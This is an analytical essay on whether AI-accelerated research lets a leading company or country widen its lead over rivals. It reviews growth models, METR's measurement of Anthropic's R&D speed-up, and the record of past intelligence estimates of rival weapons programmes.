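A follower may get the same speed-up later. Suppose the leader's pace doubles when it reaches a certain capability, and the follower's pace doubles when it gets to the same point 3 months later. By then the leader is 6 months of normal progress ahead, twice the earlier gap. But the follower can now cover that distance in 3 months, so the lead measured in time is unchanged.

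If each team's pace depends only on its own capability, and in the same way, the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay, no matter how much AI speeds up research. The gap in capability can then become very large while the lead in time stays the same. The lead grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same capability, for instance because it has fewer chips, and shrinks only if the follower finds a shortcut, such as copying the leader.

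### What holds the feedback back

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) splits the loop into two steps. People and AI systems together make algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms combined with computing power make AI more capable. The paper reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Even a company that automated all its research could slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

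AI assistance speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, estimated that software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal for overall progress to be twice as fast. That would be consistent with compute growth accounting for between a third and a half of normal progress.

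Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, which gives

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Allowing for uncertainty, she took the software speed-up to be 2 to 3 times, which would require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimated that labour would by now need to be about 10 times as fast. On these estimates, speeding up researchers' work about tenfold makes software progress only 2 to 3 times as fast.

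The same formula shows how having more chips could lengthen a lead. A follower with equally fast researchers but a quarter of the leader's computing power for experiments finds improvements at half the leader's pace.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. If a leader is three months ahead but needs four months to train, test and adopt a new model, the follower matches the leader's latest advance a month before that advance speeds up the leader's research.

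### Speed-ups measured in 2026

According to the foreign-policy think tank CFR, in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which cannot yet design their own successors.

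A team can produce eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, coding eight times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

Asking the staff isn't much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its employee survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The same doubt applies to informal reports from Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra, that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

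The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

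This judgement is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times normal.

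*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic was progressing, but much less about the reasons for its speed.

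Rivals had learned less from Anthropic itself. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. A rival reading only the public version could not have known whether the figure was 1.3 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

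METR assessed only Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying, but OpenAI's statements are not measurements of a speed-up. In the example of the two companies, the leader's pace of 2 comes from METR's figure, but nobody has provided a figure for the follower's pace.

### RAND's conditions for a permanent advantage

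A lead can also grow in ways other than faster research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two economies, each a country or a bloc. An economy has a decisive advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour in any task and stays under human control.

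It tracks the gaps between the economies in three dimensions: the quality of their AI technology (X), how widely they deploy it (Z) and their hardware (H). The gaps are logarithms, so a technology gap of 0.7 means that the leader's technology is about twice as productive. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year by

dX/dt = φ + λ₁X + β · min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρX + λ₂Z − τ · max(Z − H, 0)

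dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H.

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. A negative λ means a gap tends to close by itself as knowledge spreads; at λ = −0.14, it halves in five years. The leader learns from using AI widely (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and an income gap, Y, pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term slows deployment when deployment grows faster than the hardware can support.

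If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the economies converge when

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is always negative. If λ₁ is positive, meaning that a technology gap widens itself faster than the spread of knowledge narrows it, the condition on the right fails and the economies separate. They can also separate when λ₁ is negative. In the report's "development flywheel" example, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. βρ is therefore 0.81, far above the λs' product of 0.04, and with enough hardware the gaps would double about every year. In the "scaling wall" example, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. βρ is only 0.005, below the λs' product of 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

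With a hardware shortage and quick investment, the economies instead separate if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ), even when λ₁ is negative. The shortage slows the leader's deployment at first, but it also keeps the follower out if the leader turns its extra income into chips fast enough.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The economies converged in about a fifth of them, while in 2,024 runs the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the economies diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In this model, a longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged.

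The shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so 62.5% of them should be positive. Any positive value makes the economies separate, and runs with a positive λ₁ produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation that recent measurements can inform. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting difference between the economies:

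λ₁ = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

With a software speed-up of 2.5, in the middle of the range that Cotra used, λ₁ would be about 0.26. If the follower had a speed-up of 2 by then, only the difference of 0.5 would count, and λ₁ would be about 0.09. The gap would then double every eight years instead of every two and a half. These figures assume that a quarter of the speed-up survives, which no measurement supports, and halving that share would halve λ₁.

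The model also miscalculates the effect of a constant speed-up. If the leader's software improves faster by a fixed amount, the gap X should grow by that amount each year, whatever its current size. But the model multiplies X by λ₁, so the advantage compounds. The two calculations agree only when X is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Above that, the model exaggerates how quickly the economies would separate.

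Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases when λ₁ was negative, but in only 6% when λ₁ was positive.

### Two companies on the same curve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models research inside a leading AI company. Its full model includes computing power, human labour and the time needed to retrain models. A simpler version starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals.

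In mid-2026, one of its forecasters estimated that the uplift was 2 and that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months. The target was an uplift of 20, roughly the level at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The same curve can describe a follower. If the follower's uplift is 1.5 and it has the same doubling time, it is one doubling behind and stays five months behind throughout. If its doubling time is six months instead, it trails the leader by six months at an uplift of 2 and by ten months at an uplift of 20. A one-month difference in doubling time, which nobody could detect from outside, nearly doubles the lead.

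The starting point matters just as much. Cotra's tenfold estimate in November was for research labour in general. If Anthropic's coding uplift was also 10, it needed only about one more doubling to reach 20.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) follows the feedback from research into the whole economy. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output again. Growth then accelerates, and bigger economies grow faster. In the essay's basic model, output at time *t* is

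Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the strength of the feedback.

If *k* is 0.1 and two economies start at 1.2 and 1, they grow by roughly 14% and 11% in the first year. After eight years, the larger one has reached 30 and the smaller one 5, so a 20% advantage has become a sixfold one. Yet the smaller economy still reaches each size 20 months after the larger one. According to the essay, a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others would then catch up unless the leader had used its lead to seize something permanent, such as resources in space.

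Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The leader, or its bloc, would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a rise comparable to Britain's in the industrial revolution would take the US share to about 70%.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would require American companies to give up many foreign sales. In RAND's model, the rate at which knowledge spreads is fixed, while Forethought treats it as partly the leader's choice. Forethought's assumption seems more realistic for chips and model access than for ideas.

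A single company would have to do much more, first gaining a monopoly on frontier AI and then acquiring more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and a nine-month lead, it would have to double its capital every month to pass the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Forethought considers this unlikely.

### Why cheap models might catch up

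Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that capabilities will converge because computing power has diminishing returns. They compare a leader that multiplies its spending on training by about 3.6 every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms use that computing 2.8 times as efficiently.

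They measure performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because both models get close to the minimum of 1.7.

The lead in months grows without limit, even though the models converge in loss. The leader's effective computing power grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's 3.9-fold, so the meek developer needs 1.93 years to match each year of the leader's progress. It matches the level the leader reaches after one year 11 months late, and the level the leader reaches after five years more than four and a half years late.

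Whether the follower has caught up therefore depends on what people want from the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, but not on many measures without one. The paper is a follow-up by a group that includes all three original authors. In its example, a software engineer wants AI to do a fixed piece of work correctly. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the cheap model will eventually be nearly as good as the expensive one. Another engineer wants AI to work alone for as long as possible, and the expensive model can keep its advantage on that measure.

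The evidence in the 2025 paper is also mixed. Among models available at a similar low price, the best had been catching up with the best models at any price. But in a comparison by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

The calculation assumes that every developer gets the same algorithms at the same time, so no developer gains an advantage by using its own AI to speed up its research. If the leader kept some of its improvements secret, the cheap model would still eventually catch up on a test with a maximum score, but the lead in months would grow even faster.

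### Chips and a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains the most specific public projection of a national lead. In one of its two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the lead is still growing. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind.

The scenarios differ mostly in policy. For the long lead, the United States has to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and disrupt distillation. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, since more chips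 allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

Anthropic gives no calculation that turns these chip figures into months, but it is possible to work out what the projection requires. Suppose the American lead was seven months in May 2026, in line with Epoch AI's average, and the United States continued at its normal pace. China's pace would then have to average 84% of America's for the lead to reach 12 months by January 2028, or 61% for it to reach 24 months. If research feedback doubled the American pace throughout, those figures would fall to 73% and 53%, because China would still be moving faster in absolute terms and would cover any given gap sooner.

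A deficit of that size is plausible if chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks. By Cotra's formula, a country with researchers as fast as the leader's but an eleventh of the computing power for experiments would make software progress 30% as fast. But China has had far fewer advanced chips for years and has stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled and rented chips and to distillation. If Chinese companies' own efficiency is much of the reason, tighter controls would add fewer months to the lead.

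Anthropic also had a political purpose. It published the paper on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding listed seven assumptions in the paper that he considered unfounded. One was its short timeline for transformative AI. In January 2025, Amodei had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and the paper moved the date to 2028. Ding had been hearing since 2017 that it was two years away.

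He also doubted that armies and economies could absorb new AI within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, and China is slow to adopt some technologies even when it has strong suppliers. For example, its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejected the idea that only two futures are possible, noting that the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

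Most of this concerns the value of a lead rather than its length. Even if Chinese models were two years behind, slow adoption in both countries might leave the balance of power much as it was. The timeline matters more for the lead's length, because chip controls could backfire later. Ding warned that they could speed up the development of China's own chip industry and push supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. If the decisive years are 2026 to 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s comes too late to matter. If the decisive years are a decade away, today's controls could shorten the lead instead of protecting it.

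Ding wrote in May, before METR's assessment. He allowed that self-improvement might make AI different from earlier technologies but gave little reason to expect it soon. A measured doubling of Anthropic's pace makes the short timeline harder to dismiss, though it isn't evidence that armies will adopt AI faster.

### Where the projections part

AI can keep improving in all these projections, and a capability gap can grow in most of them. The projections differ mainly in their assumptions about what followers can copy and how much computing power they will have.

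| Projection | What spreads to followers | Followers' computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | all better algorithms, at once | constant spending | loss converges, lead in months grows |
| Sytsma | enough to close gaps at a set rate, unless feedback is stronger | grows with income | convergence or permanent separation |
| Forethought | a lot, unless the leader blocks it | grows with the economy | leader outgrows the rest only if it blocks copying |
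| Anthropic, long lead | little, after a crackdown | about an eleventh of America's | lead of 12 to 24 months |

The most important input to projections of the United States' lead over China is how well chips and copying American models can substitute for each other. China is seven months behind with far fewer chips, but this single observation is consistent both with China depending on American models and with it doing nearly as well without them. The effects of tighter controls would help distinguish these explanations, but that evidence would arrive only after the policy had been chosen.

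Two American companies have more similar access to chips, so the follower's speed-up matters most. METR's estimates of the pace of a company that had opened its records still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times normal. Suppose a leader knew it was working at 2 times normal pace and was 3 months of normal progress ahead, but knew only that its rival's pace was somewhere in that range. Six months later, the rival could be more than seven months of normal progress behind or already ahead.

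## How past judgements about rivals turned out

Governments have had to act on equally wide ranges before. In the 1940s and 1950s, scientists and intelligence officers recorded what they believed about a rival country's weapons, and we can now check those beliefs against archives that show what the rival had. Such checks are only just becoming possible for AI companies.

### A follower that thought it was the leader

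From July 1945 to January 1946, the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* that the scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August.

The German nuclear physicists at first refused to believe the news of the American atomic bomb. Werner Heisenberg, their programme's most prestigious physicist, suggested that some amateur had fooled the American government. Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover nuclear fission, had thought a bomb would not be possible for another twenty years, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*.

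The Germans seem to have assumed that the Allies faced the same difficulties they did. In June 1942, they told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that with their resources a bomb would take at least three to five years. Heisenberg admitted at Farm Hall that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. When he tried that evening, he reasoned that the chain reaction took about 80 steps and that a neutron travelled about 6 centimetres in each. He treated the neutron's path as a random walk, which gave a radius of 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that size weighs 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. Heisenberg put the weight at about one ton, and his method for finding the radius was also wrong. A team that overestimates this badly how hard a problem is will also overestimate how long its rivals need to solve it.

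In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody was publishing on fission or citing his own paper, and concluded that the Americans must have a secret programme. The silence was informative because physicists normally published. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) contrasts Flerov with the Germans, who missed this clue. In early 1945, somebody in Germany was still asking a supposed spy in the United States, whose radio the FBI controlled, where the Americans made their heavy water. By then the Americans had built huge reactors that used graphite instead.

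The transcripts are better evidence about a few people than about the German state. Only an English translation survives, the scientists may have suspected the microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing.

Allied scientists had made the opposite mistake. They had good reasons to worry that Germany was ahead, as The New York Review of Books points out, since researchers there had discovered fission. But the United States had a working reactor by December 1942 and Germany never completed one, so the Allies were ahead for much of the war, even though they feared they were behind and the Germans thought they were leading.

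### The first Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, it was clear that the United States led in nuclear weapons. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up.

In October 1946, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they doubted it could come before 1953 and were almost certain it could not come before 1951. By July 1948, their most probable date was mid-1953. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave mid-1953 again about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

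The first American test came 49 months before the first Soviet one. If the Soviets had first tested in mid-1953, the American lead would have been almost eight years. The first estimate came closest, although it had the least evidence behind it.

The analysts relied on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply, which they thought they could measure. Prewar surveys showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and Western export controls were supposed to keep out the equipment for processing it. But the Soviets had found usable deposits in the Urals. In January 1947, reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, showed that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal, and this much implied up to 60 tons of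 uranium a month. Analysts still decided that the known ore reserves could not support such a programme, trusting a weak estimate of the reserves over strong evidence of production.

Their worst-case estimate was also too late. In June 1947, they assumed that the Soviets would now progress as fast as the Americans had, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one about four months before that. They had not accounted for what Soviet spies had learned or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

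Knowing the leader's own programme well did not prevent misjudgements of a rival's. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought they would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks.

Anyone who forecasts Chinese AI progress from chip supplies and export controls is making the same kind of argument. Unlike the CIA, they can check their forecasts against the models Chinese companies release, which anyone can test.

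### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The American public was shocked, but the government had expected something like it. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2016) shows that American intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. The Soviet government had also announced in 1955 that it planned to launch satellites.

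The exact timing was harder to predict. In July 1957, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, wrote that his analysts did not have enough evidence to give a probability for any launch date. A CIA report from four days before the launch gave the impression that no launch was close. In a 1958 review, the CIA conceded that it had correctly judged what the Soviets could do but had not predicted that they would do it.

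Ryan and Keeley's article appeared in the CIA's journal, and the intelligence historian Vince Houghton warns in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that such accounts can be written to protect an agency's reputation. He has a point, since the CIA's summary of its Sputnik documents says analysts reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, whereas Ryan and Keeley describe a hedged article that month, followed by Dulles's refusal to give odds. But the estimates of 1955 and March 1957 were written before the launch, so hindsight cannot explain them.

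The United States fell behind despite having good intelligence. President Eisenhower wanted a scientific satellite programme separate from the military's missiles, and he did not see it as a race. His administration chose a rocket that would not be ready before 1958, although the Army had proposed to launch a satellite a year earlier.

### The missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* dates the Gaither Report's claim of a "missile gap" to 7 November 1957, about five weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The launch was relevant because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent.

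According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts estimated in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960, they were projecting 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. That April, a group of military and intelligence analysts could identify only one operational site, but the official estimate had hardly changed by the presidential election in November. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number at 10 to 25, and even that proved too high, so the February 1960 projection was at least five times the true figure.

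The analysts understood the missile fairly well because they could monitor test flights, but they could not see how many missiles the Soviets were producing or where they were putting them. They reasoned correctly that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles, and then based their estimates on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. CIA (1975) describes an "information gap of major proportions" that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961.

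The same analysts had done much better on medium-range missiles, so they did not exaggerate everything the Soviets had. The September 1961 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), kept their earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers, which the new evidence strongly supported.

Like the Soviet leaders, an AI company with a very large data centre may choose not to build everything it could.

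### How long the second country took

Nick Bostrom, one of the three authors of *Racing to the Precipice*, listed the dates at which countries obtained strategically important technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Six of the races were between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
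| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

The median gap is one year, but calendar years are a crude measure. The first American satellite followed Sputnik by less than four months. The first American in space flew 23 days after the first Soviet cosmonaut, but no American reached orbit until the following February.

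The choice of milestone can even change which country counts as first. The table puts the United States ahead on intercontinental missiles, although the Soviet Union had successfully tested one in August 1957.

Bostrom asked whether one AI project could become far more intelligent than humans before a second project began the same rapid rise. A gap of a few months would be more than enough if the rise took days or weeks, but if it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once.

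These gaps are a poor base rate for AI. There are only six, and they all involve the same two governments, which spent enormous sums on catching up. The table leaves out abandoned efforts, such as Germany's wartime bomb programme, because they have no date of success to compare. The gaps also include delays that a government chose, such as the American one in 1957. Still, the average American lead over China in released AI models, seven months, is similar in size to these gaps. The top American companies are only days or weeks apart, which is shorter than nearly every gap in the table.

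### Forecasts about AI

In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* forecast which company would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. The forecaster ranked five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and research automation. Google had the best average rank, 2.0, followed by Anthropic with 2.6 and OpenAI with 2.8. But the forecaster thought talent and automation mattered most, and chose Anthropic. With the published ranks, Anthropic has the best weighted average only if talent and automation each count more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other three factors.

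This forecast resolves on 31 December. It would have looked wrong on 1 November, when Google led the Artificial Analysis index, but it looked right on 18 November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first. The lead changes so often that the result depends heavily on the scoring date.

FutureSearch later gave OpenAI a 10% chance of releasing a model by 15 January 2027 that would lead on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks. That forecast is also unresolved.

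State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* set out a prediction, to be graded in October 2026, that a Chinese company would take first place on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index. At its last update, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena but had not taken and held first place, which State of AI thought was about one release cycle away. By the end of October, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, so the prediction had failed on that leaderboard.

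A forecast based on a trend line did worse. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) measured how many months open models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December. No open model had caught up by that date.

Dborin himself had not believed the headline forecast. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed just under five months. Open models had quickly narrowed the gap in coding from 15 months to one or two, but had fallen further behind on most of the other tests. The forecast was wrong because it relied on a single index, and a check available at the time showed the problem.

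Company leaders seldom make statements about rivals that are precise enough to score. In April 2026, Dario Amodei said that China would replicate the capabilities of Claude Mythos within 12 months, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an AI-generated report that gets some details of Mythos wrong. The deadline is April 2027, so the prediction is unresolved. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at hacking, but nobody has said how many of Mythos's other abilities a model must match to count as replicating it.

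In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said Chinese technology was just months behind. That fits the measured gaps, but "months" could mean anything from two to 20. He also said he had always been confident that Google would return to the top, but he said this after Google had returned, so it cannot count as a forecast.

### DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

Two releases in 2025 tested competitors' expectations. The first was DeepSeek's R1, on 20 January. State of AI reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 narrowly beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, including the mathematics competition AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%) and the coding test SWE-bench Verified (49.2% to 48.9%).

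Investors had plainly not expected it, and a week later the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, in one day. People inside AI companies reacted more calmly. Amodei wrote that month that the model underlying R1 was roughly in line with the ongoing fall in costs, and that it performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and said that the company would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

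OpenAI had less reason to be shocked than investors did. It had announced o3, a stronger model than o1, a month before R1 came out, so it knew DeepSeek had matched its previous model, not its best. But Altman's remark suggests he had revised his view of the lead. Amodei's comment is weaker evidence of what he had expected, because he made it afterwards, in an essay defending export controls. Some outsiders did predict the result. State of AI's 2024 report, published three months before R1, forecast that an open model would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning tests.

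The second was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November. Two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising. If OpenAI had fully expected Gemini 3, it would probably have changed its priorities before the launch. But it released GPT-5.2 only three weeks after Gemini 3, so that model must already have been well advanced. OpenAI may have been surprised more by how quickly customers responded than by what Google could build.

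People outside the industry seem to have been more surprised by R1 and Gemini 3 than the companies were, as with Sputnik. But the companies' earlier expectations are mostly private, and nobody has published a dated OpenAI estimate of how good either model would be.

### Which way the errors ran

| Judgement | Outcome | Estimate of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| German physicists: the Allies are behind | American bomb in 1945 | too low |
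| Allied scientists: Germany may be ahead | no German bomb | too high |
| American analysts, 1948: Soviet bomb probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | too low |
| American analysts, March 1957: Soviet satellite possible that year | October 1957 | correct |
| American analysts, February 1960: 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 | 25 at most | too high |
| American analysts, June 1961: about 250 to 300 medium-range launchers | supported in September 1961 | correct |
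| State of AI: a Chinese company takes first place | not on Artificial Analysis | too high |
| Trend line: open models level by 3 December 2026 | still behind | too high |
| FutureSearch: Anthropic leads at the end of 2026 | ahead on 18 November | unresolved |
| Amodei: China matches Mythos by April 2027 | matched at hacking, by Anthropic's account | unresolved |

A leader can't correct for these errors by always assuming that its rivals are stronger, or weaker, than they look. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949 and overestimated it in 1960. Its analysts had become more wary after the first mistake, and Sputnik had made them warier still.

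The errors were more alike in their causes. Analysts went wrong when they used ore reserves, a rival's supposed intentions or their own team's difficulties to judge what they could not see. The two correct calls concerned things that analysts could partly observe, such as rocket tests, or that the rival had announced. An AI company can at least partly observe a rival's released models, but it has to infer what the rival's internal models can do.

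The ranges were also too narrow. The Soviet Union had its first bomb before the earliest date in every estimate Steury describes, and the number of Soviet launchers in 1961 was far below the bottom of the projected range. An AI company that estimates its lead at two to six months should probably widen that range considerably in both directions.

### Remembered surprises and useful warnings

The table cannot show how often judgements about rivals are wrong, because its cases are not a random sample. An unexpected bomb leads to inquiries, histories and the release of documents, while a correct estimate of medium-range missiles interests mainly specialists. People even remember Sputnik as an intelligence failure, although the agencies had expected it. A fair test would score every estimate an agency made in some period. For AI, companies would have to record their private forecasts about rivals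 and publish them later.

Accounts given afterwards are not neutral either. At Farm Hall, the German physicists soon began to say that they had never really wanted a bomb, which was more flattering than admitting they had failed to understand one. Bernstein and Cassidy find that the recordings made there do not support this claim.

A warning can also benefit the person who gives it. During the missile gap, the Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, often estimated more Soviet launchers than the other agencies did. In September 1961, it still put the number at about 50 and expected 250 by mid-1963, while the main estimate for mid-1963 was 75 to 125. The Air Force's intelligence chief had predicted that the Soviets would have 50 missiles in place in mid-1960; according to Weapons and Warfare, they had four. The Army often dissented with lower estimates. The Soviet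 government also had reason to exaggerate, and its propaganda encouraged Americans to believe it had a large missile force.

AI companies' statements can also serve their interests. Anthropic's warnings about China support the export controls it wants, and a company that is raising money may want its rivals and investors to think its next model is very strong. Such statements can still be true, but these interests make them weaker evidence.

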